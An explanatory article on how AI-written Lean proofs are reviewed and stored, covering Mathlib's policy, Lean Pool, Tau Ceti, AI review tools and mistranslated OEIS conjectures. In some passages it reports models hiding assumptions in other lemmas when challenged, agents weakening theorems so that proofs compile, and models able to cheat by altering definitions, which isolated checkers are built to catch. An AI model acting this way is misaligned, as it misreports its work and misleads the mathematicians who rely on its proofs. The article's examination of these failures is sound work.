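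Alfredo Moreira-Rosa considered disclosure irrelevant. He wrote that nobody asks whether a contributor had help from a friend, and that reviewers should judge quality and ban people who flood the queue with bad work. Niels Voss accepted the rule but warned against disadvantaging pull requests merely because they were made with AI help, since that would give people a reason to lie.

That would be hard to avoid even if every reviewer were fair. Reviewers are volunteers who can pick pull requests from a queue, and by May 2026 some of these carried the label "LLM-generated". If reviewers tend to pick other work first, people who disclose will wait longer, without anyone deciding to penalise them. Chris Henson, who thought AI use shouldn't in itself count against a pull request, admitted that he couldn't help noticing a correlation with quality. Mathlib has been testing software that assigns each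 pull request to a suitable reviewer, which should reduce this effect.

In his reply to Paris, Commelin linked to another forum discussion, "What to do with 'slop' PRs". No later rule specifically about such pull requests is known. In June 2026 the contribution guidelines still had no cap on submissions like the OEIS's or arXiv's, and no fixed penalty for sending unchecked machine-written code.

### What the models of late 2026 write

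According to the guidelines, as of March 2026 AI-written code missed Mathlib's standard "by a large margin", and meeting the standard required writing Lean by hand. That wording was still there in June, but models have since become enormously better at proving things. In October, Buzzard wrote on his blog, Xena, in *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), that language models were solving hard problems that people could not. He had been leading a project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, and had announced in the title of his previous post that Anthropic had done it first.

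Asher and Pellegrino's November comparison gives some idea of whether the code has become easier to build on. They compared Mathlib, two smaller libraries whose contributions people review (CSLib for computer science and PhysLib for physics), and four libraries that AI systems wrote with little or no line-by-line human review. They also included Mathlib's collection of one-off proofs, which its community writes and reviews but doesn't expect others to build on.

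| Measure | Mathlib | CSLib and PhysLib | Four AI-written libraries | Mathlib's one-off proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts proved inside a longer proof, per theorem | 0.21 | 0.31 to 0.64 | 0.81 to 3.22 | 0.89 |
| Instances, as a share of all items | 10.7% | 5.4 to 6.2% | 0.8 to 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Private items | 1.1% | 3.4 to 4.1% | 14.0 to 37.1% | 3.3% |
| Theorems with three or more explicit arguments | 23% | 24 to 31% | 44 to 54% | 19% |

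The AI-written libraries are harder to build on than the human-reviewed ones on all four measures. Other people can't reuse a fact proved inside a longer proof unless it is also stated as a separate lemma. An instance is a registration that lets Lean apply general results automatically. For example, once the integers are registered as a ring, every theorem about rings applies to them. Other files can't use private items, and anyone using a theorem has to supply its explicit arguments by hand.

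The one-off proofs help separate the effect of authorship from that of purpose. They contain about as many buried facts per theorem as the two AI-written libraries closest to Mathlib, so those libraries may differ from Mathlib on this measure partly because their code was written to reach one goal. The one-off proofs resemble Mathlib on the other three measures, so purpose doesn't explain why the AI systems registered so few instances or made so many items private. That agrees with Ilin and Nugent's finding that agents are weakest at design.

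These figures describe a few libraries that differ in subject, size and age, and Asher and Pellegrino leave open whether their statistics track what reviewers mean by quality. The AI-written libraries also don't meet the policy's condition that a person understands and vouches for the code. No published expert review like Ilin and Nugent's covers code by the models of autumn 2026, let alone code that a Mathlib expert directed and checked. The March verdict is therefore still plausible for unsupervised output, but the advice to write Lean by hand may already be out of date for experts. The vouching rule will last longer, because it doesn't depend on how good the models are.

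### AI as a reviewer

If models can write code faster than people can review it, they might also review it. In February 2026 Kim Morrison presented a review program on the forum (Morrison (2026), in *botbaki*). Contributors could call it up on a pull request and rate its comments, and Morrison used the ratings to improve its instructions. Sébastien Gouëzel tried it on one pull request. It found two real mistakes (a misnamed lemma and a repeated command) and made two bad suggestions, and he thought it well worth pursuing.

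Xie and colleagues ran a larger test with OpenAI's Codex, using GPT-5.4. They gave it 500 versions of pull requests that Mathlib had accepted and 500 that authors had later revised or that never got in. All of them compiled. Codex correctly called 92 percent of the accepted versions ready, but only 12 percent of the others unready. Of the 875 versions it called ready, 460 (53 percent) were, compared with 50 percent expected by chance, so its approval was almost useless to a reviewer. Its objections were more reliable, since 60 of the 83 versions it called unready were in the unready group.

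Newer models may well do better, and the test was harsh in counting a version as unready even if its author later changed only a small detail. Xie and colleagues did not give human experts the same test. On these results, reviewers could let such a program raise objections and send pull requests back to their authors, but they would still have to make every decision to accept one themselves.

By May 2026, Mathlib seemed to be using AI review programs alongside human reviewers. The Lean community's *Maintainers page* listed a 151-line topology contribution that its author had refined with Claude Code and labelled as LLM-generated. Two AI review programs and several people had commented on it. After 43 days in review, a member of the reviewer team had recommended it, and it was back with its author for further changes.

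## Merely-true, Lean Pool and Tau Ceti: separate libraries for machine-written proofs

Mathlib's reviewers can't read all the Lean code that models produce, and they say most of it falls short of their standards. The Lean community could put this code in a separate library instead of refusing it. In *sloplib*, Buzzard (2026) asked the community's forum in February what would go wrong with that. He imagined a copy of Mathlib to which AI systems would add whatever they could prove, and which they would repair whenever Lean changed. The proofs might be ten times as long as an expert's and the definitions clumsy, but the library would contain complete proofs of theorems that mathematicians needed. He wrote that most maintainers seemed horrified by the idea, but that he had no coherent argument against it.

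He was asking because Mathlib grows slowly. It lacks the definitions needed to state many current research questions, and a model can't prove a theorem until it can be stated. Buzzard guessed that fewer than 1,000 more definitions would be enough to state the big new theorems in every area of mathematics. He thought a careless library could have them in months, while the existing approach would take at least several years.

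### The objections and Buzzard's replies

Anne Baanen, a co-author of *Growing Mathlib*, expected such a library to need a lot of powerful machines just to compile it. Another participant, Bryan Wang, worried that it would outgrow the average mathematician's computer. Buzzard agreed that compile times might rise sharply, but said this might be solvable because there was so much money in AI mathematics.

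Later measurements suggest that a library's compile time depends more on its size than on how clumsy its proofs are. In September, Ilin (2026) compiled three libraries on the same machine. Mathlib took 16 minutes per million lines, Lean Pool (which mixes human and machine work) took 19, and Tau Ceti (which AI systems write) took 21. But Lean Pool needed nearly three times as much memory as Mathlib.

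Joseph Myers suspected that proofs would lengthen at every level. If each step is ten times too long, each proof uses ten times too many lemmas, and the library holds ten slightly different versions of each theory, the library is 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times too long.

The machine-written code of late 2026 is not that bad. Asher and Pellegrino found that the median proof was 12 tokens (words and symbols) long in CSLib, which people review, and 34 in CSLib Frontier, a machine-written library that also covers computer science. The two libraries contain different theorems, though. Tau Ceti has less repetition than Myers feared. About 1 percent of its theorems are stated twice, compared with 2 percent in Mathlib, but that count would miss near-duplicates.

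Buzzard replied that the length of a proof may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. Alex Kontorovich, another mathematician in the discussion, expected other agents to clean up the code. Agents can shorten it, but the reductions so far are small. Two library-wide clean-ups of Lean Pool together removed about 100,000 lines and cut its compile time by 3 and 6 percent.

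The participants disagreed most about definitions, whose meaning Lean can't check. Chris Henson reported spending significant effort checking any definition that AI had helped write, and Michael Rothgang considered finding the right definitions the hardest part of formalising differential geometry. Shreyas Srinivas had spent an evening asking GPT-5.2, now an old model, to formalise a classic theorem that computers on a network can't always reach agreement. The early definitions went smoothly, but then the model added absurdly strong assumptions to its lemmas. When Srinivas objected, it moved them to other lemmas or changed the definitions.

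Buzzard thought that people would need to check only the important definitions and that this wouldn't take long. Kontorovich relayed a more optimistic argument from the AI researcher Christian Szegedy, who holds that mathematics is robust because a wrong definition causes problems later, and an AI would then go back and fix it, as people do.

That works only for errors that make a later proof fail. Suppose a model defines a group and accidentally requires that *a* × *b* always equals *b* × *a*. Every theorem that holds for all groups can still be proved, and some become easier to prove. Lean may not expose the mistake until someone tries to prove that a specific example, such as the rearrangements of three objects, is a group. A library that kept adding general theorems could grow for a long time before anyone tried this.

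Chris Birkbeck raised the concern that once a rough version of a result existed, nobody might bother to bring it up to Mathlib's standard, and anyone who did might get little credit. Buzzard suggested an experiment in a separate project that depends on Mathlib, where people could improve the main definitions and gradually move the proofs across. This would leave people work to do, but it wouldn't solve the problem of credit.

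By July, Buzzard had concluded that large AI-generated developments of mathematics were inevitable. The Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* recounts how OpenAI's model Sol wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks, whereas Mathlib took nine years to reach 2.3 million.

### Merely-true: accept whatever compiles

Kim Morrison said in Buzzard's thread that Morrison and Johan Commelin had thought about such a library, called merely-true, in late 2025. The blog post *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance* reproduces its rules. Under these rules, software compiles each contribution and merges it automatically if it has no errors, no `sorry` and no added axioms. Organisers approve each account by hand, and only if they can link it to a person, laboratory or company. Approved contributors may rewrite or delete one another's work, but those who start edit wars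 or vandalise the library face increasingly long suspensions.

No reviewer checks what the entries mean, so a vacuous definition like Paris's Fejér kernel identity would enter the library at once. The organisers set very low expectations of quality at the start. The blog post supports doing without human review because reviewing would take time away from libraries like Mathlib. The organisers also hoped the collection would serve as training data, in which case models would be trained on its empty entries too.

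Vetting contributors also helps protect against malicious code. Lean is a programming language, and a file can run commands on the computer that compiles it, so Buzzard ran Sol's code in a sandbox, an isolated environment.

When Lean changes version, the organisers would save a copy of the old library and delete every file that no longer compiles. Contributors' agents could repair and restore them. The objection in the blog post is that this would regularly remove large parts of the library, and Lean Pool's experience supports that. In six upgrades, the share of its projects that stopped compiling was 75, 64, 70, 13, 2 and 51 percent. Ilin also reports that in the last upgrade, 95 of the 97 repair jobs finished successfully, although the combined library needed further fixes. Restoring the deleted files is therefore realistic as long as somebody keeps running the agents.

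Morrison and Commelin never launched merely-true.

### Lean Pool: automatic checks and a model's opinion

Lean Pool, which Vasily Ilin and Justin Asher created at a University of Washington hackathon, works more like arXiv than Mathlib. It collects finished projects by people and machines, and most of them don't depend on one another. Each project must have complete proofs, an open licence, and a card that names its authors and sources and describes its main results in ordinary language.

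Ilin adds that a project must formalise a named, known result. This keeps out most arbitrary theorems without anyone having to judge them, because someone outside the library has already taken an interest in the result. It also keeps out new definitions and lemmas that might be useful but haven't yet led to a known result.

On 21 September 2026 Lean Pool had 211 projects, of which 70 were human-written, 102 machine-written and 39 mixed. Together they had 3.2 million lines, a fifth of them from one project on the equations of fluid flow. Its *lean-pool* page has since listed 406 projects and 14.9 million lines, more than six times the size of Mathlib.

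Contributions go through Mathlib's automatic style checks and some stricter ones. A language model then compares the formal statements with the project's description and considers each submission's novelty, significance, sources and code. Most of its reports recommended acceptance. The verdicts agreed in only 37 of 69 pairs of reports on the same submission. Some of the changed verdicts may have been right, because the code or the reviewing model may have changed between the two reports. Nobody independently checked how accurate the reviews were. By late September a maintainer had disabled the review service, although the project's page still describes a language model's review as a step before merging.

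Those figures come from a paper that AI produced, except for one page that Ilin wrote himself. Some of them are unflattering, which makes them slightly more credible.

An agent maintaining a library can make a broken proof compile again by adding an assumption, which leaves a weaker theorem under the old name. Ilin notes that some auxiliary assumptions became stronger during the September upgrade, and that a successful build doesn't show that every statement still means what it did before.

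### Tau Ceti: human plans, machine authors and machine reviewers

Tau Ceti tries to build one coherent library, as Mathlib does, but with AI systems writing all the code. The Mathlib Initiative is incubating it with the Lean FRO, a nonprofit that, according to its *About* page, formed in 2023 to improve Lean. People write the roadmaps, which set out what mathematics the library should contain, and the rubrics, which instruct reviewers.

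According to Tau Ceti's README, an agent picks an unclaimed roadmap item and submits code for it, normally at most 3,000 new lines at a time. Software compiles the code and checks its style. AI reviewers then assess it against rubrics for qualities such as correctness, reuse, generality and naming, and block it, request changes or approve it. The contributor can revise the code or dispute the verdict. If the reviewers approve it, software tests it with the rest of the library and merges it.

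Under the adversarial rubrics, reviewers should look for vacuous statements and for misformalizations, which are formal statements that don't match the original's meaning. They should also look for "pushing around the lump in the carpet", which presumably means moving an unproved assumption from one lemma to the next, as GPT-5.2 did to Srinivas.

Tau Ceti had 1.5 million lines on 21 September. By November, Asher and Pellegrino counted 6.5 million lines and 366,101 theorems, definitions and similar items, nearly three times as many lines as Mathlib. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 18,000 hours to read Tau Ceti, or nine years of full-time work.

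The project has prototype systems in which people and AI judges compare versions of a review, and Tau Ceti keeps a public archive of evaluation data. No published error rate for its reviews is known. Some indirect evidence suggests that the rubrics help. Buzzard had expected machine-written libraries to be full of definitions without the supporting theorems that make them usable. The median definition in Tau Ceti has five theorems about it, compared with two in Mathlib, and 30 percent of Tau Ceti's definitions have fewer than three, compared with 57 percent of Mathlib's. These counts don't show whether the theorems are the ones users need, and Tau Ceti still registers far fewer instances than Mathlib.

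Tau Ceti's organisers also address Birkbeck's worry. They won't send material to Mathlib themselves, but Mathlib's contributors may adapt it. They promise to keep recent research out of the roadmaps if somebody registers a credible plan to formalise it, and to delete material that gets in the way of a student's project. They won't hold back standard graduate-level material. In their view, a correct and reusable version shouldn't stop anyone from writing a better one.

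| | Merely-true | Lean Pool | Tau Ceti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the content | Approved contributors | Contributors, within admission rules | People, through roadmaps |
| Who checks the meaning | Nobody | A language model | AI reviewers with human-written rubrics |
| What happens when code breaks | Organisers delete it, and agents may restore it | Agents repair it | Agents repair it |
| Status and size | Never launched | 14.9 million lines | 6.5 million lines in November 2026 |

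Physicists have a similar arrangement. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (2026) contrasts Physlib, which often closes low-quality AI contributions, with PhyslibAlpha, a companion library meant for them.

### Can AI reviewers catch what AI authors miss?

Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose 50 new definitions are wrong and each reviewer notices 80 percent of the wrong ones. The first reviewer leaves 10 errors. If the second reviewer's oversights are independent of the first's, 2 errors remain, and a third reviewer probably catches those. But if all three overlook the same 10 errors, perhaps because they learned the same misreading from the same sources, all 10 remain however many such reviewers the library adds. Each reviewer tested alone would score 80 percent in both cases, so a library needs to measure how much its reviewers' mistakes overlap.

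Independent reviewers also raise more false alarms. If each one wrongly objects to 10 percent of the 950 good definitions, one reviewer flags 95 of them, and three flag about 257 between them. The authoring agent has to answer every false alarm, and may damage good definitions if it gives in too easily.

There is good evidence that models notice errors people miss. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 statements that were written and reviewed by hand, then checked in three AI audits using models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The audits found mistakes in 11 of the formal statements. In 7 other cases, the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. This supports AI review of human work, but it is weaker evidence for AI review of AI work, where author and reviewer are more alike.

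AI reviewers catch some of the errors that AI agents make. For *Vertex Operator Algebras in Lean* (2026), agents wrote all of the code, and several models from different developers reviewed every main result. The team corrected or narrowed statements that a reviewer found overstated. These corrections don't show how many errors all the reviewers missed.

Tests with known answers can show how reliably models review formal statements. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) gave six models 197 formal statements from 18 projects, 110 of which did not match the intended mathematics. The results varied with the model and the wording of the prompt. The test scored only the verdicts, so a model could get credit for rejecting a bad statement for the wrong reason. In the Mathlib test, Codex approved too readily, so its approvals were less reliable than its objections.

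An adversarial rubric can counter a reviewer's tendency to approve, and it works well for known failures that people can describe, such as vacuous statements. It is less useful against unfamiliar errors, because a reviewer that shares the author's misunderstanding of a concept will accept the wrong definition however hard it looks for faults.

Using models from different developers should reduce this overlap but not remove it, because the models learn from many of the same textbooks and from Mathlib. Another way to reduce it is to withhold the original paper from the reviewer. In *EconCSLib* (2026), a library for economics and computation, a model translates each Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the paper, and a person compares the translation with the paper. A model that has read the paper may read the intended meaning into code that lacks it. Without the paper,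 it would have to translate Paris's Fejér definition as "for every positive *y* and every real *x*, true".

AI review can therefore catch much of the incoherence that people already know to look for. It is weakest on definitions that look reasonable but are subtly wrong. Ilin and Nugent make a related distinction between expert complaints that agents can fix on their own and those that persist because fixing them requires judgment about future reuse.

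People could instead check only the statements and leave the proofs unread. *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* (2026) proposes this for a library on inverse problems, the study of how to recover causes from measurements. Human reviewers would confirm that each statement matches the mathematics. If Buzzard's guess of 1,000 definitions is right and each takes half an hour to check, the work would take 500 hours, which a small group could manage in a year.

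Statements that use only Mathlib's definitions are even quicker to check. In July Buzzard took under five minutes to confirm that a 1,076-line AI-written file contained a counterexample to a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's, because its statement used only concepts from Mathlib. Martin Dvořák, a participant in Buzzard's February thread, would have limited an AI library to theorems of this kind. That would remove most of the danger, but it would also exclude the missing definitions, which were most of the benefit Buzzard wanted.

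### Who pays for the computing

Tau Ceti's contributors pay for the models that write their code. For now the organisers pay for the initial checks and reviews of individual contributions, though according to the project's README they "don't really have a budget even for this". They have switched off the system that started reviews automatically, so people now run reviews from the command line, and contributors can use their own subscriptions.

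This saves the project money but weakens the check if verdicts vary from run to run. If a bad contribution has a one-in-five chance of approval each time, a contributor who privately runs the review up to five times has a 67 percent chance of getting an approval to post.

The cost of reviewing depends heavily on how thoroughly the model reads. Ilin estimates a median cost of 20 cents per report for Lean Pool's 285 older reports, but $89 for six more recent ones, for which the model read large submissions in portions. Tau Ceti's 6.5 million lines would make about 2,170 contributions of 3,000 lines each. Reviewing each once would cost about $430 at the lower price and $193,000 at the higher.

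The organisers want large contributors, mainly AI companies, to cover the cost of reviews by donating money or running their own models, so that individuals can get free reviews. But if a company reviews its code with the model that wrote it, the review is most likely to miss the errors the model missed when writing the code. The organisers could avoid this by accepting money and choosing the reviewing model themselves.

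They have no solution for researchers who can't afford to generate code. They mention public funding, cheaper open models and campaigning for limits on what AI can do, but describe each as difficult. In Buzzard's thread, Wrenna Robson reported that a basic Claude Code subscription provided less than an hour's work in every four, and that anything more was far too expensive. Robson also warned that the money now flowing into the field may not last. After the September upgrade of Lean, half of Lean Pool's projects needed repairs before they would compile. A library that could no longer pay for its agents could stay on its last working version, but people using a newer Mathlib could not easily build on it.

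## Checked proofs of the wrong statement

A formal statement that uses only Mathlib's concepts is quick to check, but conjectures in the OEIS take more work. Contributors write them in English and ordinary notation, so someone has to translate a conjecture into Lean before a program can try to prove it. Lean checks the proof of the translated statement, but it can't check whether the translation matches the English. In 2026 two research groups ran AI systems on hundreds of translated OEIS conjectures, and the results began to appear in the database's entries.

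### DeepMind's 492 conjectures

In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, started with 2,649 open conjectures from the OEIS. They had the company's Gemini model pick 500 that were interesting, not famous, and suitable for automated proof. A Gemini-based agent then translated the 500 into Lean. A Lean upgrade caused problems with eight, which left 492.

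Their proving agent started from a Lean file containing a statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof. Several copies of Gemini filled in parts of the proof and used Lean's error messages to correct them. Another Gemini model ranked the unfinished attempts, and the agent mostly continued from the most promising ones. It could pass small steps to AlphaProof, DeepMind's specialised theorem prover. It could also try to settle a conjecture by proving it false.

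The researchers guarded against bad translations in two ways. Before attempting a conjecture, the agent had to prove "test lemmas", which confirm that the Lean definition produces the sequence's first few terms. People also reviewed the solutions and accepted 44 as new answers to correctly translated conjectures.

### Adamczewski's benchmark

In *OEIS Open*, Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI (2026) reused the 492 statements to compare general-purpose models. He gave each model a command line, a text editor, Lean with Mathlib, some computer algebra software, and up to $50 of computing per conjecture. A model succeeded if it submitted a complete Lean proof of the statement or of its negation. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of the 492 (30 percent), GPT-5.5 settled 26 percent, and Gemini 3.5 Flash settled 22 percent. With up to $200 per conjecture, Claude Fable 5 settled 44 of a random 100. Across all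 the experiments, the models settled 160 statements.

The successful attempts cost $6 to $10 on average, depending on the model, about the same as DeepMind's. The models were a few months newer than DeepMind's, and a simple set-up was enough. Giving them 476,000 mathematics papers to search made no difference.

A model with a command line can cheat, for example by changing a definition so that the conjecture becomes trivially true. Adamczewski therefore had each model work in one isolated environment, compiled its proof in another, and checked the result in a third with a program called SafeVerify. SafeVerify compares the theorem and its definitions with a trusted copy, and rejects proofs that use any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones. But the trusted copy is the Gemini agent's translation, which Adamczewski used without further checks. If that translation is wrong, a valid proof of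 the mistranslated statement still passes every test.

### Two errors found on the first day

Adamczewski announced his results to the OEIS mailing list on 24 August 2026 and asked people to check the translations before relying on them. Members reported two errors that day in the thread *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*.

Within three hours, Antti Karttunen pointed out that the claimed disproof for A379240 was wrong. In the formal version, two other sequences, A376418 and A129251, were mixed up, so the statement was about the wrong one. The model correctly proved that statement false, but the proof has no bearing on the conjecture in the OEIS, which remains open.

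The test lemmas should have made such a mix-up less likely, but they may have covered only A379240 itself, or the two confused sequences may begin with the same terms, as different sequences often do. For example, joining *n* points on a circle with straight lines divides it into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for *n* = 1 to 5. A five-term test would not distinguish this sequence from the powers of 2, but with six points the maximum is 31 rather than 32.

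D. S. McNeil found the other error a few hours later. Somebody had conjectured that a certain sequence has a value for every positive integer *n*. The formal version covered every natural number, and in Lean the natural numbers include 0. The model disproved that version by taking *n* = 0.

A simpler claim has the same problem. Every positive integer has a positive multiple whose digits are all 0s and 1s: 3 has 111, 4 has 100 and 7 has 1,001. The only multiple of 0 is 0. If `ZeroOneDigits m` means that *m* has only those digits, then these are two ways to write the claim in Lean:

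```
∀ n : ℕ, ∃ m : ℕ, 0 < m ∧ n ∣ m ∧ ZeroOneDigits m
∀ n : ℕ, 0 < n → ∃ m : ℕ, 0 < m ∧ n ∣ m ∧ ZeroOneDigits m
```

The upper line is false because *n* could be 0. The lower line is true because `0 < n →` limits the claim to positive *n*. Lean would accept a disproof of the upper line, and the disproof would be correct.

M. F. Hasler, another member of the list, asked how a wrong disproof could pass an automatic check, and whether any machine-verified proof might have a small mistake hidden in its statement. Adamczewski confirmed that the proofs were sound but the statements had been formalized incorrectly. Hasler noted that even "positive" is ambiguous, since in French it includes zero.

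The experiment used three separate AI systems. One translated the conjectures, another tried to prove or disprove them, and a third rewrote each proof in English with access to the OEIS entry. The third system flagged the problem at zero, adding a caveat that the counterexample was not a positive integer. The website still listed the conjecture as disproved, because the score depended only on the formal statement. McNeil suggested a separate category for such cases.

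### Why a cheap solution is a warning

The disproof for A379240 cost less than $1, and the disproof that used the case of zero cost $1. Adamczewski recommends being sceptical of any solution that cost less than $5. A mistranslated statement often has an easy answer, such as an exceptional case the proposer didn't mean to include, and a model that tries small numbers first will find it quickly. A correctly translated conjecture has usually passed such tests already, because people compute the early cases before making a conjecture.

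In an invented example, 25 of the 492 translations, or about 5 percent, are wrong. The model settles 100 translations for under $5 each, of which 20 are wrong, and 47 for more, of which 2 are wrong. Overall, 22 of the 147 solutions, or 15 percent, are for wrong translations. Editors who receive only the solved conjectures therefore see about three times the translator's error rate.

The $5 rule would also flag many good solutions. Adamczewski found that the success rate rose by about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending. At that rate, Opus would have settled about 20 percent of the conjectures with $5 each, so the rule would flag around two thirds of its solutions.

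Most of those are probably sound, since many of the conjectures are obscure rather than hard. For 47 percent of them, the sequence's OEIS entry lists no links or references. Problems that specialists care about are much harder for models to settle. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on 68 of Paul Erdős's open problems, which Bloom had chosen for their interest and difficulty. GPT-6 Astra settled 3 percent of them with a budget of up to $300 per problem.

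A proof's high price is weaker evidence that the translation is right, because replacing one sequence with a similar one may produce a question as hard as the original.

### How many translations are wrong

Two volunteers found two bad translations among the 160 settled conjectures in an afternoon, while looking at whatever interested them. The true share of bad translations is therefore at least 1 percent and probably higher.

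Adamczewski also rechecked Opus's solutions with Comparator, a newer program that does the same job as SafeVerify. Comparator rejected the solutions to five conjectures whose Lean versions had "an unusual defect", and accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of computing resources, which lowers the total from 147 to 144. It is unclear whether the defect changed the meaning of the five statements. If it did, up to seven of the 160 are faulty, or about 4 percent.

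DeepMind's review does not give a reliable upper limit on the rate of bad translations, because its figure of 44 solved conjectures counts only solutions that passed the review, and the reviewers may have set aside others that failed. Adamczewski understood the reviewers to have found no bad translations among the 44. On that reading, a true rate above 7 percent would be unlikely, because it would produce 44 good translations in a row less than one time in twenty.

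People also write faulty statements, as the AI audits of the *Annals* collection found. The error rate should be lower for integer sequences, since most conjectures about them involve only whole numbers and elementary operations. Someone could measure it by comparing all 160 settled statements with their OEIS entries, which would take 80 hours at half an hour each.

### Recording a result in an entry

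Michael De Vlieger, an OEIS editor, has begun to note these results in entries such as A340738. At first only the Lean files and short proof sketches were available, which made precise citation difficult. Adamczewski has since published an English version of every accepted proof. He recommends linking to the Lean file as the authoritative version and crediting DeepMind's researchers or anyone else who settled a conjecture earlier. The OEIS bans AI-written submissions, but a human editor is recording these results.

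A wrong note in an entry does lasting damage because people looking for open problems will skip a conjecture that seems settled. An editor could reduce the risk by recording who compared the formal statement with the entry. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a person has checked that the two match or only Lean has checked the proof.

Editors can often check a disproof without reading any Lean. In 2015 the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun made a conjecture about sums over the divisors of a number. One case of it is that if you add up 1/(*d* + 31) for every divisor *d* of *n*, different values of *n* never give the same total. A model disproved it at a cost of $25 with *n* = 5 and *n* = 1,829:

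- The divisors of 5 are 1 and 5, which give 1/32 + 1/36.
- The divisors of 1,829 are 1, 31, 59 and 1,829, which give 1/32 + 1/62 + 1/90 + 1/1,860. The last three fractions add up to 1/36.

Both totals are 17/288. Anyone can compare them with Sun's own wording, so the check doesn't depend on whether the translation was right. The same check would have exposed the disproof at zero immediately.

An editor has no such shortcut for a proof that a conjecture is true for every *n*, and has to read the formal statement, the definitions it uses, and the range of each variable. Asking the proposer may be quicker. OEIS entries usually name the person who made a conjecture, and Sun alone proposed about 180 of the 492 (37 percent).

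DeepMind's agent settled a problem on a list by the mathematician Ben Green, but only for real-valued functions. Green told the researchers that he had meant complex-valued functions, which taught them the value of asking what a problem's author intended. They then found a possible counterexample to the complex version, and the agent proved that it worked.

Sometimes the error is in the original wording. Two of Erdős's problems asked about the "density" of a set, meaning roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to it. For some sets, this share never settles as the count goes higher. Numbers that begin with the digit 1 make up 11 percent of the numbers up to 999 and 56 percent of those up to 1,999, and the share keeps swinging between those levels. Mathematicians call the bottom of the swing the "lower density" and the top the "upper density". DeepMind's agent found proofs that used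 the ordinary density, which led to the wording being corrected to lower density in one problem and upper density in the other. The agent then solved the corrected versions too.

### Checking definitions against listed terms

Software can do part of the comparison. *Sequencelib* (Moreira and Stubbs, 2026) describes a Lean library of OEIS sequences. Each definition has a tag giving the sequence's A-number and starting index. A server can, for example, run a definition on the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3, compare the results with the expected values 1, 2, 4 and 8, and have Lean prove each equation.

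Moreira and Stubbs formalised more than 25,000 sequences, using programs from an earlier machine-learning project as definitions, and proved more than 1.6 million theorems about their values. That is about 64 values per sequence, many more than a few test lemmas cover. Translators using such a library wouldn't need to write a new definition every time a conjecture mentions another sequence, and would have fewer chances to confuse A376418 with A129251.

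Matching the listed terms doesn't show that a definition is right. When Moreira (2026) announced *Sequencelib* on the OEIS mailing list, Andrei Zabolotskii replied with a list of doubtful definitions. The one for A105062 was almost certainly wrong and probably computed a different sequence. For several others, the OEIS lists few terms because more are hard to compute, so there was no reason to expect the program to be right beyond them. A003860 is a finite sequence, so its definition should not give values after the last term. All of these definitions had matched the listed terms. Three days later, Moreira reported that the project had begun tagging such definitions as "low confidence".

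Sequencelib can also prove that two definitions agree for every *n*, which is much stronger than agreement on 64 terms. It has such a proof for the number of groups of each size, one of the hardest sequences in the OEIS to compute. These proofs help if the two definitions come from different readings of the entry, since a shared misreading would affect both.

The library would not have prevented the error at zero, because its functions accept any natural number. It ignores values below the starting index only when it generates theorems and documentation, so a conjecture about "every *n*" would still include 0 unless the translator excluded it. Since the tag records where each sequence starts, a program could exclude lower values automatically.

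### OpenAI's 372 results

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 results on open problems. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reported the company's warning that results without a formal proof might contain errors. *‘Pure insanity’* (Signal Desk, 2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge, said OpenAI had formalised 300 main results from 719 manuscripts in Lean, about 42 percent. This is not the share of the 372 results that have machine-checked proofs, because a result can have several manuscripts.

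OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Signal Desk attributes the withdrawals to a sign error, the kind of proof mistake that Lean catches. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 14 more that had needed repairs by 10 October, which they consider normal for new mathematics. After four days of reading, these 17 made up just over 2 percent of the manuscripts.

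*Scientific American*, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), called the results verified in Lean "all but certain to be correct". That is a fair description of the theorems as written in Lean, but they solve the published problems only if the Lean statements match the originals. Leech and colleagues noted on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that they did.

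The work needed to confirm a match varies widely. One of the most important results is that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Its Lean statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function, so a specialist can read it in minutes. Someone outside OpenAI has also replicated the Lean check. Another manuscript answers a famous question about whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions. Its 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the same release. Nobody had confirmed either by 10 October, so a reader has to check those as well.

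According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. If the model misread a few in a way that made them easier, those would be overrepresented among the 372 it solved, just as faulty translations are among the solved OEIS conjectures. A misreading would also be harder to spot, because the fields involved are much further from elementary arithmetic.

OpenAI published the manuscripts in its own GitHub repository. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes rules for revising and citing them that draw on advice from an independent group of mathematicians, and mentions that the company is considering community-hosted alternatives. arXiv could hardly be one of them under its present rules, because a single submitter limited to two papers a month would need 30 years to post 722 manuscripts.

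### Who compares the statement with the source

Proof-checking programs need a formal statement that somebody trusts. In Rute's thread *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (2025), on the Lean community's forum, Timothy Chow distinguished famous conjectures from the ordinary theorems in a preprint. A famous conjecture can have one formal version that many people scrutinise, as Mathlib's `RiemannHypothesis` does. He thought an average referee would find it very hard to check that the Lean version of an ordinary theorem matches the one in the paper, even with an honest and helpful author. He suggested setting that problem aside for the time being.

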